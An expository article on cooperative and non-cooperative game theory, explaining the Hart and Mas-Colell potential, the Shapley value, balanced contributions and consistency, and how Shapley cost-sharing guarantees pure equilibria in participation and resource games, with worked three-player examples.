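# Proving that equilibria exist with the Hart and Mas-Colell potential in games with shared payoffs

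## Shared payoffs, pure equilibria and the potential argument

In a game with shared payoffs, several people jointly produce a payoff or a cost, each decides independently whether and where to take part, and a fixed rule divides the result among the participants. Examples include households splitting the bill for a cable and drivers slowing one another down on a road. Besides affecting fairness, the rule can determine whether people settle into an arrangement that nobody wants to leave or may keep changing their minds forever. In 1989 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell assigned a single number, the potential, to every list of jointly produced payoffs, and later writers used these numbers to prove that stable arrangements exist.

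### Games and pure equilibria

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. An action profile lists one action per player. A pure equilibrium is a profile in which no player gains by changing only their own action.

Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin, and the first player wins if the faces match, the second if they differ. In each of the four profiles, the losing player would have won by turning their own coin over. If the loser does so each time, play goes through all four profiles and returns to the first.

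John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may choose their actions at random (in matching pennies, each player tosses the coin). For shared networks, this is often not enough. Chen and Roughgarden (2007) point out in *Network Design with Weighted Players* that a randomized equilibrium may put all its probability on outcomes that are each unstable, so that some player wants to switch actions once the outcome is known. A designer who can choose the rules therefore has good reason to look for rules that guarantee a pure equilibrium.

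### Worths, sharing rules and a cable network

The worth v(S) of a set S of players is the payoff they produce together, or the negative of the cost they incur together; the empty set has worth zero. A cooperative game assigns a worth to every set of players. A sharing rule is a formula f(i,S) for what player i receives when exactly the players in S take part. The rule is budget-balanced if the shares add up to v(S) for every S. Equal division is always budget-balanced, but the marginal-contribution rule, which gives player i the difference v(S) − v(S without i), usually is not.

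These notions apply to a multicast network, in which consumers connect to a common broadcaster. Suppose three households can share a trunk line whose total cost is 63, however many use it. They could instead lay private lines, which would cost 60, 30 and 20 respectively. The trunk is the cheapest way to connect all three, so the worth of the full set is −63. The second and third households on their own would do better with two private lines, so their joint worth is −50. The remaining question in the cooperative theory is how to divide the 63 so that no group prefers to break away.

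Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, contrast this with a model in which each household picks its own links. Now every link has its own worth function and its own division of the cost, and a household pays the sum of its shares over the links it uses. In their general version, each player i has a list of permitted actions, every action is a set of resources, and player i's payoff is

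u_i(a) = the sum, over the resources r that player i has picked, of f_r(i, S_r(a)),

where S_r(a) is the set of players who have picked r in profile a. This is a resource game. Nothing in the definition limits how the worth at a resource depends on who is there, and it may be positive at one resource and negative at another.

A participation game is simpler. Each player only decides whether to join, and those who join share the worth. Players who stay out receive a fixed outside payoff, which may be zero. A participation game is therefore a resource game with one shared resource, plus a private resource for each player that yields the outside payoff.

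### A three-player example

One set of worths will serve as the standard example. Three players produce

v(1) = 6, v(2) = 4, v(3) = 2, v(12) = 8, v(13) = 8, v(23) = 4, v(123) = 11,

where v(12) is short for the worth of the set {1,2}. Players 1 and 2 get in each other's way, since together they produce 8 although apart they would produce 10. Players 1 and 3 neither help nor hinder each other.

Dividends make such statements precise. For any non-empty set T, the unanimity game of T gives a coalition worth 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Every cooperative game can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of unanimity games, and the coefficient of T's game is the dividend of T. One can compute dividends from the smallest sets upwards. A single player's dividend is the player's own worth, and the dividend of a larger set is its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller sets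 inside it. For {1,2} this gives 8 − 6 − 4 = −2. For all three players it gives 11 − (6 + 4 + 2 − 2 + 0 − 2) = 3. Meir, in *A Note on Potential Functions, Congestion Games, and the Shapley Value*, writes the dividend as an alternating sum: the worth of T, minus the worths of its subsets with one member fewer, plus those with two fewer, and so on.

The Shapley value is the sharing rule that splits each dividend equally among the members of its set. When all three players take part, player 1 receives 6 − 1 + 0 + 1 = 6, player 2 receives 4 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 3, and player 3 receives 2 + 0 − 1 + 1 = 2. When only the players in a set S take part, the rule uses only the dividends of subsets of S.

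| Players present | Worth | Dividend | Equal shares | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {2} | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| {3} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {1,2} | 8 | −2 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 |
| {1,3} | 8 | 0 | 4, 4 | 6, 2 |
| {2,3} | 4 | −2 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 11 | 3 | 3.67 each | 6, 3, 2 |

The better-known definition of the Shapley value uses orders of arrival. The players of S enter one at a time, and each player's value is the change in worth when that player enters, averaged over all orders. In the example, player 1 adds 6 on arriving first, 4 after player 2 alone, 6 after player 3 alone, and 7 on arriving last. Player 1 is first in two of the six orders and last in two, so the average is (6 + 6 + 4 + 6 + 7 + 7)/6 = 6, as before. The two definitions always agree. In the unanimity game of T, the whole payoff of 1 appears when the last member of T enters, and each member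 is equally likely to be that one, so each has an average of 1/|T|. Averages add up across a sum of games, so the result extends to every cooperative game.

Both equal division and the Shapley value are budget-balanced. The marginal-contribution rule would give the players 7, 3 and 3 in the full set, a total of 13, but they produced only 11.

Suppose the three players are in a participation game with outside payoffs of 3.8 for player 1 and 2.5 for each of the others, and that those who join divide the worth equally. Start with players 1 and 2 inside. Player 3 joins, since a third of 11 is more than 2.5. Player 1 now receives 3.67 and leaves for 3.8. Player 3, left with a share of 2, leaves for 2.5. Player 1 then returns for a share of 4, so players 1 and 2 are inside again. The other four profiles are not equilibria either, because player 2 wants to join when nobody is inside, when only player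 1 is, or when players 1 and 3 are, and player 3 wants to leave when no one else is inside. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium.

With Shapley shares and the same worths and outside payoffs, players 1 and 2 join and stay. They receive 5 and 3, and player 3 would get only 2 by joining them. The different outcome is therefore due only to how the worth is divided.

### Game potentials

Checking every profile by hand is practical when there are only eight. For larger games, the standard tool is a game potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to each action profile and changes in line with the payoff of whichever player changes action. The concept goes back to a 1996 paper by Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley. Suppose player i alone changes action, and let Δu and ΔΦ be the resulting changes in player i's payoff and in Φ. The four usual kinds of potential differ in how closely ΔΦ must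 follow Δu.

| Kind of potential | Condition, for every player i and every move by i alone |
|---|---|
| Exact | Δu = ΔΦ |
| Weighted | Δu = w_i ΔΦ, with a fixed positive factor w_i for each player |
| Ordinal | Δu > 0 exactly when ΔΦ > 0 |
| Generalized ordinal | if Δu > 0, then ΔΦ > 0 |

A function that meets one condition also meets those below it. The last two conditions differ only for moves that leave the mover's payoff unchanged, because an ordinal potential must then stay constant while a generalized ordinal potential may rise or fall. Authors place the weights differently. Meir multiplies the player's gain, rather than the change in the potential, by the weight, which only replaces each w_i with its inverse. In cost games, where players minimize their costs, writers usually define the potential so that it falls with each improvement.

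The proof that a pure equilibrium exists is the same for all four kinds. Starting from any profile of a finite game with a potential Φ, let one player at a time make a move that raises that player's own payoff, for as long as such a move exists. Each move raises Φ, so play can never return to an earlier profile. Since there are finitely many profiles, the moves must end at one where nobody can gain by moving alone, which is a pure equilibrium. A shorter proof starts from a profile that maximizes Φ. This profile is a pure equilibrium because a profitable move by one player would raise Φ further, which is impossible.

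A game has the finite improvement property if every sequence of profitable moves by single players ends. A finite game with this property always has a generalized ordinal potential. Let Φ(a) be the number of other profiles from which some chain of profitable moves leads to a. If a profitable move goes from a to b, then every profile that leads to a also leads to b, and so does a itself, so Φ(b) is larger than Φ(a). Matching pennies and the equal-shares game above both contain a cycle of profitable moves, so neither can have a potential of any kind.

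A game with a cycle of profitable moves can still have a pure equilibrium. *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Harks and Klimm, 2012) studies games in which two players of different weight each choose a single resource. If costs only rise or only fall with the load, a pure equilibrium always exists, yet some of these games contain such cycles. So for a particular game, a potential is sufficient but not necessary for a pure equilibrium to exist.

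### What a potential leaves open

The argument proves only that at least one equilibrium exists. Suppose three households choose between a cable that costs 3 and a cable that costs 1, and the users of each cable split its cost equally. If all three use the cheap cable, nobody wants to move. If all three use the expensive one, each pays 1, and moving alone to the cheap cable would also cost 1. Both profiles are therefore equilibria, and one costs three times as much as the other. Three is the largest possible ratio for three players. Kollias and Roughgarden note in *Restoring Pure Equilibria to Weighted Congestion Games* that in network cost-sharing with k players, the worst equilibrium can cost k times the optimum however the shares are defined.

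Even the best equilibrium can cost more than the optimum. In the multicast example with the trunk at 63, equal division would charge each household 21. The third household has a private line at 20, so it leaves. The other two would then pay 31.50 each, so the second leaves for its line at 30. The first would have to pay 63 alone, so it switches to its own line at 60. The only equilibrium therefore has three private lines and a total cost of 110. For equal shares and k players, Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the best equilibrium costs at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k times the optimum, and that no smaller bound holds in general. With three players the bound is 11/6, and the ratio in the example approaches it as the price of the trunk falls towards 60.

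The proof does not show that players reach an equilibrium quickly. It bounds the number of moves only by the number of profiles, which doubles with every player added to a participation game. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005), in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, cite a construction by Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar in which players who always choose their best reply need exponentially many moves to reach an equilibrium. A better algorithm may not help either. *Computing Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Shapley Value Weighted Congestion Games* (2017) studies a class of games that all have potentials. Finding a pure equilibrium in these games is PLS-complete, even when costs are linear in the load plus a constant. This means it is as hard as any search for a local optimum in which each step is easy to compute.

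### Costs in proportion to weight

The equal-shares example used worths and outside payoffs chosen to cause a problem. Problems also arise under a rule many people would propose unprompted, that users pay for a resource in proportion to how much they use.

Congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973, are resource games in which the cost of a resource to each user depends only on how many use it. They always have an exact potential. In a weighted congestion game, each player i has a weight w_i, such as a volume of traffic. A resource with total load x has a cost of c(x) per unit of load, so player i's cost for using it is w_i c(x). The players on a resource split its total cost x c(x) in proportion to their weights. In the special case of a cable with a fixed price, c(x) is that price divided by x.

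Chen and Roughgarden constructed a network of such cables with no pure equilibrium and three players, who all want to reach the same destination. With weights of 4, 1 and 2, and costs scaled to whole numbers, the trunk to that destination costs 1,050. Two links feed into the trunk, link A at a cost of 1,170 and link B at 1,230.

| Player | Weight | One route | The other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 | private line at 1,773 | link A, then the trunk |
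| Small | 1 | access fee of 90, link A, then the trunk | link B, then the trunk |
| Medium | 2 | private line at 1,525 | link B, then the trunk |

Suppose an equilibrium exists in which the small player uses link A. The medium player would have link B to itself and would pay at least 1,530 (1,230 for the link plus two sevenths of the trunk), so it takes its private line. The large player would then share link A and the trunk with only the small player and pay four fifths of both, or 1,776, so it also prefers its private line. This leaves the small player alone, paying 2,310. It could pay 2,280 by switching to link B and the trunk, so this is not an equilibrium.

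Suppose instead that the small player uses link B. The medium player then gives up the private line, because joining link B costs it at most 1,520, two thirds of the cost of link B and the trunk. With both of them on the trunk, the large player joins through link A and pays 1,770, which is 1,170 plus four sevenths of the trunk's 1,050. The small player now pays 560, of which 410 is for link B. On link A it would pay 474, made up of the fee of 90, a fifth of 1,170 and a seventh of the trunk, so it moves again.

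The margins are narrow, 3 units in 1,773 at one point, but the example does not depend on the players having very different weights. Chen and Roughgarden show that the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest can be arbitrarily close to 1. With only two players, networks of fixed-price cables always have a pure equilibrium under proportional shares.

Roads and data links have costs that rise with the load, and there two players are enough to cause failure. Fotakis and colleagues, and separately Libman and Orda, built networks without a pure equilibrium for two players with weights 1 and 2. Goemans and colleagues found another in which the costs are polynomials of degree at most two. Harks and Klimm then settled which cost functions are safe. They call a set of continuous cost functions consistent if every weighted congestion game with costs from that set has a pure equilibrium, whatever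 the weights and the permitted actions. For games with three or more players, only two kinds of set are consistent:

- sets of affine functions, c(x) = ax + b;
- sets of exponential functions, c(x) = a e^(φx) + b, with the same φ for every resource.

For two players the condition is looser. All the functions must be monotonic, and any two that are not constant must be affine transformations of each other. Cables at fixed prices satisfy this because their costs per unit of load, p/x and q/x, are multiples of one another, so they are safe for two players. They are not safe for three because these costs are neither affine nor exponential. The cost functions that engineers use also fall outside the safe sets. The most common choice for road traffic, following the US Bureau of Public Roads, is a fourth power of the load, and Harks and Klimm show that some three-player game with these costs has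 no pure equilibrium. There is also no quick test for a given game, because Dunkel and Schulz proved that deciding whether a weighted congestion game with nonlinear costs has a pure equilibrium is strongly NP-hard.

One can keep proportional shares and restrict what players may do. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (2024) restates a theorem of Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking that an equilibrium exists if each player's permitted actions are the bases of a matroid, as when a player must pick a fixed number of resources from a list, in any combination. For costs that never fall with the load, no weaker condition on the actions guarantees an equilibrium, and routes through a network generally violate this one. One can also accept a weaker form of stability. *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2020)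 considers profiles in which no player can cut their cost by more than a given factor, and such profiles always exist if the factor is large enough. Kollias and Roughgarden kept the costs, weights and routes but replaced proportional shares with Shapley values, which gives every one of these games a potential.

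## The Hart and Mas-Colell potential of a cooperative game

Paying people what they add to a joint effort is an old principle in economics. Applying it directly to the worths gives the marginal-contribution rule, which would pay out 13 in the three-player example although the players produce only 11. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, points out that such payments usually add up to more or less than there is to share. Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, kept the principle but applied it to different numbers. They assigned a number P(S) to every set S of players and gave player i P(S) − P(S without i).

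Hart and Mas-Colell had presented the idea a year earlier in *The potential of the Shapley value* (1988), as the latest step in a trend towards simpler solutions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets are sets of payoff vectors, and one game may have several of them. The core is a single set of payoff vectors, the Shapley value is a single vector, and the potential is a single number.

P has to meet two requirements:

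- P(empty set) = 0;
- for every non-empty S, the differences P(S) − P(S without i), added up over the members i of S, equal v(S).

P(S) is the potential of the cooperative game among only the members of S, with the same worths for S and its subsets. The second requirement, which economists call efficiency, means that the rule f(i,S) = P(S) − P(S without i) is budget-balanced.

The 1989 paper studies how to divide a payoff among a given set of players. The players make no choices, and the construction doesn't involve equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley's paper on game potentials came seven years later. A game potential depends on what every player does, whereas the HMC potential depends on who is present and what they can produce.

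### The recursion

In the second requirement P(S) appears once for each member of S. Solving for it gives

P(S) = [v(S) + the sum over i in S of P(S without i)] / |S|.

The right-hand side of the formula contains only the worth of S and the potentials of smaller sets. Starting from the empty set, the formula therefore gives the potentials of single players, then those of pairs, and so on. Each step gives exactly one value, so exactly one function meets both requirements. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, proves existence and uniqueness with this argument alone.

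| Players present | Worth | Potentials of the sets with one player fewer | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| {2} | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| {3} | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| {1,2} | 8 | 6 + 4 | 18/2 = 9 |
| {1,3} | 8 | 6 + 2 | 16/2 = 8 |
| {2,3} | 4 | 4 + 2 | 10/2 = 5 |
| {1,2,3} | 11 | 9 + 8 + 5 | 33/3 = 11 |

In the full set, player 1 receives 11 − 5 = 6, player 2 receives 11 − 8 = 3 and player 3 receives 11 − 9 = 2. These are the Shapley shares. The differences also equal the Shapley shares in the smaller sets. In {1,2}, for example, player 1 receives 9 − 4 = 5 and player 2 receives 9 − 6 = 3.

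Budget balance enters the derivation only through the term v(S) in the numerator, and uniqueness depends on it. Without budget balance, any function that is zero on the empty set would do, including the worth v itself, whose differences are the marginal contributions. If a rule distributes a total other than the worth, the same recursion works with that total in place of v(S), but gives a different function with different shares. The first requirement, P(empty set) = 0, is only a convention, since starting from P(empty set) = 10 would raise every potential by 10 and leave every difference unchanged.

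Shapley characterized his value in 1953 by four conditions. The shares must add up to the worth, interchangeable players must receive the same, a player who never adds anything must receive nothing, and the value of a sum of two games must be the sum of their values. H. P. Young showed in 1985 that one can replace the last two with the condition that a player's value depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. Hart finds it remarkable that a single equation can replace such lists. He adds that one needs to apply it only to the game in question and its subgames, while the usual axioms compare large classes of games. The comparison slightly overstates the potential's advantage, because requiring all shares to be differences of one function already restricts the rule strongly.

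### Why the differences are Shapley values

The proof uses dividends. For every set S, let Q(S) be the sum of dividend(T)/|T| over all non-empty subsets T of S. Taking player i out of S removes the terms for the sets that contain i and no others, so

Q(S) − Q(S without i) = the sum of dividend(T)/|T| over the subsets T of S that contain i.

The right-hand side is i's Shapley value in S. Adding these values up over the members of S counts each dividend(T)/|T| exactly |T| times. The total is the sum of all dividends inside S, which is v(S). Since Q is also zero on the empty set, it meets both requirements. Only one function does, so Q is the HMC potential:

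P(S) = the sum over non-empty T in S of dividend(T)/|T|.

For the three players this gives 6 + 4 + 2 − 2/2 + 0/2 − 2/2 + 3/3 = 11. The worth is the same sum without the denominators, 6 + 4 + 2 − 2 + 0 − 2 + 3, which also equals 11, but only by coincidence. For {1,2} the potential is 9 and the worth is 8, because the potential includes only half of the loss of 2 that these players cause each other. The potential and the worth are always equal when no players help or hinder one another, since the dividends of all sets of two or more players are then zero.

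Other writers use the theorem as the definition. *Shapley Meets Tutte* (2026) studies cooperative games whose players are the edges of a graph, and defines the potential by requiring each edge's marginal contribution to it to equal the edge's Shapley value. It connects the potentials of these games with chromatic polynomials, which count the ways to colour a graph so that neighbouring points have different colours.

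### The potential as an average

Splitting the fraction in the recursion gives

P(S) = v(S)/|S| + the average over i in S of P(S without i).

We can apply the same formula to each potential on the right-hand side, and repeat this until no players remain. Suppose the n players start in a room and leave one at a time in random order. At the start, and after each departure except the last, we divide the worth of the coalition still in the room by its number of players. The potential of the full set N is the expected sum of these quotients.

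An explicit formula follows. When s players remain, every set of that size is equally likely to be the one in the room, so a given set S is there with probability s!(n − s)!/n!. It then contributes v(S)/s. Hence

P(N) = the sum over non-empty S of [(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!] v(S).

With three players, the coefficients are 1/3 for single players, 1/6 for pairs and 1/3 for the full set, and the potential is 12/3 + 20/6 + 11/3 = 11. A cable with a fixed price of 63 is a simpler case because every non-empty set of users has a worth of −63. As three users leave one at a time, the cost per head is 21, then 31.50, then 63, and the potential is minus the sum of these, or −115.50.

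Hart and Mas-Colell describe the potential as an expected normalised worth. We choose a size s from 1 to n with equal probability, then choose a set of that size at random and multiply its worth by n/s. This gives what the whole group would produce at the same worth per head. In the example, the average worth per head is 4 for single players, 3.33 for pairs and 3.67 for the full set. The mean of these is 3.67, so the potential for three players is 11.

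Casajus (2014), in *Potential, value, and random partitions*, found an interpretation that needs no scaling. The potential is the expected total worth of the teams when all the players are divided at random by the following process. The players arrive one by one, and the k-th arrival picks one of the k players now present, themselves included, with equal probability. Arrivals who pick someone else join that player's team, and those who pick themselves start a new one. The probability of a particular division into teams is the product of (b − 1)! over its teams, divided by n!, where b is the size of each team and n is the number of players.

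| Teams | Probability | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1/6 | 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 |
| {1,2}, {3} | 1/6 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| {1,3}, {2} | 1/6 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| {2,3}, {1} | 1/6 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| {1,2,3} | 1/3 | 11 |

The expected output is (12 + 10 + 12 + 10)/6 + 11/3 = 11. This agrees with the explicit formula in general because the probability that a given set S is one of the teams equals the coefficient of v(S). The other n − s players may split up in any way, and the products for all these ways add up to (n − s)!, so the probability is (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!.

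Casajus proposes the potential as an index of how concentrated power is in a voting body. In the corresponding game, a set of members has worth 1 if it can pass a motion and 0 if it cannot, and adding members to a winning set never makes it lose. With three members, the potential is 1 under a dictator, 5/6 under majority rule and 1/3 under unanimity. Majority rule and unanimity both give each member a Shapley value of 1/3. The index therefore reflects how easily a winning group forms as well as how power divides among the members.

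### Balanced contributions

For three players a sharing rule consists of twelve shares: one for each single player, two for each pair and three for the full set. The potential has only seven values for non-empty sets. A rule whose shares are differences of one function must therefore satisfy some relations between its shares, and Roger Myerson had identified them in 1980. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, restate his condition, balanced contributions. For any two members i and j of S,

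f(i,S) − f(i, S without j) = f(j,S) − f(j, S without i).

Player i gains or loses as much from j's presence as j does from i's. In the example, player 1's Shapley share rises from 5 to 6 when player 3 joins players 1 and 2, and player 3's share rises from 1 to 2 when player 1 joins players 2 and 3. For any rule derived from a potential, the two players' changes in payoff both equal P(S) − P(S without i) − P(S without j) + P(S without i and j), which stays the same when i and j are swapped.

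Conversely, every rule with balanced contributions comes from a potential. Suppose the players of S arrive one at a time, and each receives the share that the rule awards them in the set then present. Swapping two consecutive arrivals leaves the sum of these shares unchanged, which follows from rearranging the balanced contributions condition. Such swaps can turn any order into any other, so the sum depends only on S, and we can write it as P(S). If player i arrives last, the shares of the others sum to P(S without i), so i's share in S is P(S) − P(S without i).

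Equal division fails this test. If player 1 arrives first and player 2 second, they receive 6 and 4, for a total of 10, but in the opposite order they receive 4 and 4, for a total of 8. With Shapley shares, the total is 9 in either order. Hart's *Classical Cooperative Theory II* compares balanced contributions to the condition from calculus that a list of functions can be the partial derivatives of a single function only if their mixed derivatives agree.

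The marginal-contribution rule satisfies balanced contributions, with the worth v as its potential, so this condition alone does not single out the Shapley value. Myerson proved that balanced contributions and budget balance together do. This restates the uniqueness theorem, because balanced contributions guarantee that a potential exists and budget balance determines which one.

### Buying off the players

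The fact that every order yields the same total also explains a zero-sum game that Hart and Mas-Colell (1992) constructed in *A Non-Cooperative Interpretation of Value and Potential*. Its two players are outsiders to a cooperative game. A buyer wants to buy off all the players of the cooperative game and chooses the order in which to approach them. A price setter names their prices and tries to make the total expense as high as possible. The value of this zero-sum game, the expense that each side can secure against the other, is the HMC potential.

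In each round, the price setter names a price for each member of the remaining set S, and the prices must add up to v(S). The buyer picks one member, pays the price, and continues with the rest. Suppose we have shown that buying off any smaller set costs its potential. Picking player i then costs the buyer i's price plus P(S without i) in total. By the recursion, these totals add up to |S| times P(S) over all the members of S. The smallest total therefore cannot exceed P(S), and the price setter reaches P(S) by making all the totals equal, which means charging P(S) − P(S without i) for each player i. This price is the player's Shapley value. The buyer can hold the expected expense to P(S), whatever the prices, by picking a member uniformly at random.

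In the example, the opening prices are 6, 3 and 2. If the buyer takes player 3 for 2, the prices of players 1 and 2 become 5 and 3. If the buyer then takes player 1 for 5, player 2 is left alone and costs 4, for a total of 11. Starting with player 1 instead costs 6, then perhaps 3 for player 2 and 2 for player 3, again 11. If the price setter asked 3.67 for everyone at the start, the buyer would take player 1 first and then pay only 5 for the other two, or 8.67 in all.

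### Consistency

The potential led Hart and Mas-Colell to discover the property of consistency, which appears in the title of their 1989 paper. A rule is consistent if, when some players take their shares and leave, applying the same rule to what remains gives the other players what they would have received anyway. To make this precise, we need to define what the remaining players can now produce. We also need a rule that applies to any list of worths, as equal division and the Shapley value do.

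Let R be the players who leave. For any set S of the players who stay, the reduced game has the worth

v(S and R together) − the sum over k in R of f(k, S and R together).

The members of S can still use the abilities of R, the players who left, but must pay them what the rule would award them if only S and R took part, not what they received in the full game. Hart considers this way of reducing a game especially natural for allocating costs.

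Suppose player 2 leaves the three-player example and the rule is the Shapley value. Player 1 alone now obtains 8 − 3 = 5, which is what players 1 and 2 produce together minus player 2's share in that pair. Player 3 alone obtains 4 − 3 = 1. Together they obtain 11 − 3 = 8, which is 2 more than the 6 they obtain separately. They split this surplus equally, so player 1 ends with 6 and player 3 with 2, as before.

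The potential can be used to prove that this always works. The proof uses the function P(S and R together) − P(R), defined for the sets S of remaining players. This function is zero when S is empty, and its differences are the Shapley values of the members of S in the game played by S and R together. By budget balance, these values add up to the worth of S and R together minus the shares of R, which is the worth of S in the reduced game. The function is therefore the potential of the reduced game, so the remaining players have the same Shapley values in the reduced game as in the original one.

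The theorem in the 1989 paper is stronger. If a rule is consistent and, in two-player games, gives each player their own worth plus half of the surplus, then it is the Shapley value in all games. Budget balance is not among the assumptions, because it follows from them:

1. Take a player who produces c alone and add a second player who contributes nothing. The two-player condition gives the first player c and the second nothing. When the second leaves, consistency implies that a single player with worth c receives c.
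2. In any game, let everyone except player i leave. What remains is the worth of the full set minus the others' shares. Player i receives all of it by step 1, and by consistency this equals i's original share. The shares therefore add up to the worth.
3. Let everyone except players i and j leave. By budget balance, i's own worth in the reduced game is i's share in the original game without j, and likewise for j. The two-player condition makes their shares differ by exactly as much as their own worths, which is the balanced contributions condition.

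Myerson's theorem then completes the proof. In Step 2 many players leave at once, but it is enough to assume consistency when one player leaves at a time. Casajus and colleagues note that Hart and Mas-Colell proved these two versions of consistency equivalent.

A. I. Sobolev proved a similar theorem in 1975 with a different reduced game. In his, the departing player joins one of the others at random and always receives their own share from the full game. If player 2 leaves, the reduced worths of players 1 and 3 are 5.5 and 1.5 instead of 5 and 1. Their joint worth is still 8, and they again end with 6 and 2. Casajus and colleagues present Sobolev's theorem with budget balance as one of its conditions.

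Hart calls consistency "essentially equivalent" to the existence of a potential, with the qualification needed because the equivalence also depends on the two-player condition. Equal division is consistent, because if some players leave with the average share, the rest divide what is left and also receive the average. But it has no potential, as the two orders of arrival showed. It differs from the Shapley value even for two players, because it ignores what each could produce alone. *Nonsymmetric values under Hart-Mas-Colell consistency* examines what happens under other two-player conditions. It measures each player's payoff on that player's own scale and finds that potentials built with such scales generate essentially all consistent values, including ones that treat players unequally. In two-player games, these values give both players the same gain, measured on their own scales, over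 what each would have alone.

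## From one cooperative game to a game with many resources

Monderer and Shapley introduced game potentials in *Potential Games* (1996). In the last section, they made the first link to the potential that Hart and Mas-Colell had defined for cooperative games, by turning a cooperative game into a game in which each player chooses whether to join or stay out. They nevertheless wrote that both pairs of authors used potential theory but that otherwise "our works are not connected". Meir quotes this remark and observes that the connection turned out to be quite strong.

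### Joining or staying out

Take a participation game with worth v, a budget-balanced sharing rule f, and a fixed outside payoff c_i for each player i. Meir's restatement omits the outside payoffs, so those who stay out get nothing. The theorem is true either way:

The participation game has an exact potential if and only if f pays every set of participants their Shapley values.

Suppose first that the shares are Shapley values, so that f(i,S) = P(S) − P(S without i), where P is the HMC potential. Define

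Φ(S) = P(S) − the sum of c_j over the members j of S.

When player i joins and S becomes the set of participants, i gives up c_i and receives P(S) − P(S without i). Player i's payoff and Φ both change by P(S) − P(S without i) − c_i. When i leaves, both changes have the opposite sign. Players have no other moves, so Φ is an exact potential.

For the other direction, suppose that some exact potential exists, of whatever form. Choose two members i and j of S and start with both of them outside and the rest of S inside. If i joins first and j second, their gains add up to

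[f(i, S without j) − c_i] + [f(j,S) − c_j].

If j joins first, the gains add up to

[f(j, S without i) − c_j] + [f(i,S) − c_i].

Both routes begin and end at the same profiles, so both sums equal the same change in the potential. The outside payoffs cancel, which leaves

f(i,S) − f(i, S without j) = f(j,S) − f(j, S without i).

This is the balanced contributions condition. By Myerson's theorem, the only budget-balanced rule that satisfies it is the Shapley value.

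The argument is a special case of a general test by Monderer and Shapley, which *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) restates. A game has an exact potential if and only if the movers' gains add up to zero around every loop in which two players take turns moving, twice each, and return to where they began. In a participation game, this requirement is exactly the balanced contributions condition.

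Equal division does not satisfy balanced contributions in the three-player example, so the equal-shares game has no exact potential, whatever the outside payoffs are. It can still have a pure equilibrium. If outside payoffs are zero, for example, everyone joins because all the equal shares are positive. The claim that only the Shapley value and its weighted variants guarantee an equilibrium in every resource game is much stronger and needs a different proof.

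As an example with Shapley shares, suppose that players who stay out get 0 and that joining costs the three players 4.5, 3.5 and 0.5 respectively. A joining cost affects a player's decision in the same way as an outside payoff of that size.

| Participants | P(S) | Joining costs | Difference | A profitable move, with the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | player 1 joins, 1.5 |
| {1} | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | player 3 joins, 1.5 |
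| {2} | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | player 3 joins, 0.5 |
| {3} | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | player 1 joins, 1.5 |
| {1,2} | 9 | 8 | 1 | player 3 joins, 1.5 |
| {1,3} | 8 | 5 | 3 | none |
| {2,3} | 5 | 4 | 1 | player 1 joins, 1.5 |
| {1,2,3} | 11 | 8.5 | 2.5 | player 2 leaves, 0.5 |

The difference is largest for {1,3}, where it equals 3, and this set is the only pure equilibrium. It also has the highest worth net of joining costs, 8 − 5 = 3, but in other games different sets can maximize the two quantities. With outside payoffs of 3.8, 2.5 and 2.5, for example, the potential is largest at {1,2}. Player 2 joins because its share of 3 exceeds its outside payoff of 2.5, although it adds only 2 to the worth. All three players together receive 8 + 2.5 = 10.5, and they would receive 11 if player 2 stayed out.

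### Adding the potentials

In a resource game, each resource r has its own worth function v_r and therefore its own HMC potential P_r. Meir's theorem says that if the users of every resource divide its worth by the Shapley value, the sum of these potentials,

Φ(a) = the sum over all resources r of P_r(S_r(a)),

is an exact potential of the whole game. To prove it, let player i switch from one action to another while everyone else stays put.

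1. Some resources belong to both of i's actions or to neither. They have the same users before and after the switch, so i's share and the term in Φ stay the same.
2. At a resource that i gives up, the users change from S to S without i. Player i loses a share of P_r(S) − P_r(S without i), and the term in Φ falls by this amount.
3. At a resource that i takes up, the users change from S without i to S. Player i gains P_r(S) − P_r(S without i), and the term in Φ rises by this amount.
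4. Player i's payoff is the sum of i's shares. Adding up the changes over all resources gives Δu = ΔΦ.

Suppose the players in the standard example choose between two workshops, each with the same worths as before. Because the workshops are identical, only how the players are grouped matters.

| Grouping | Φ | Shapley payoffs of players 1, 2, 3 | Payoffs under equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| all together | 11 + 0 = 11 | 6, 3, 2 | 3.67 each |
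| {1,2} and {3} | 9 + 2 = 11 | 5, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 2 |
| {1,3} and {2} | 8 + 4 = 12 | 6, 4, 2 | 4, 4, 4 |
| {2,3} and {1} | 5 + 6 = 11 | 6, 3, 1 | 6, 2, 2 |

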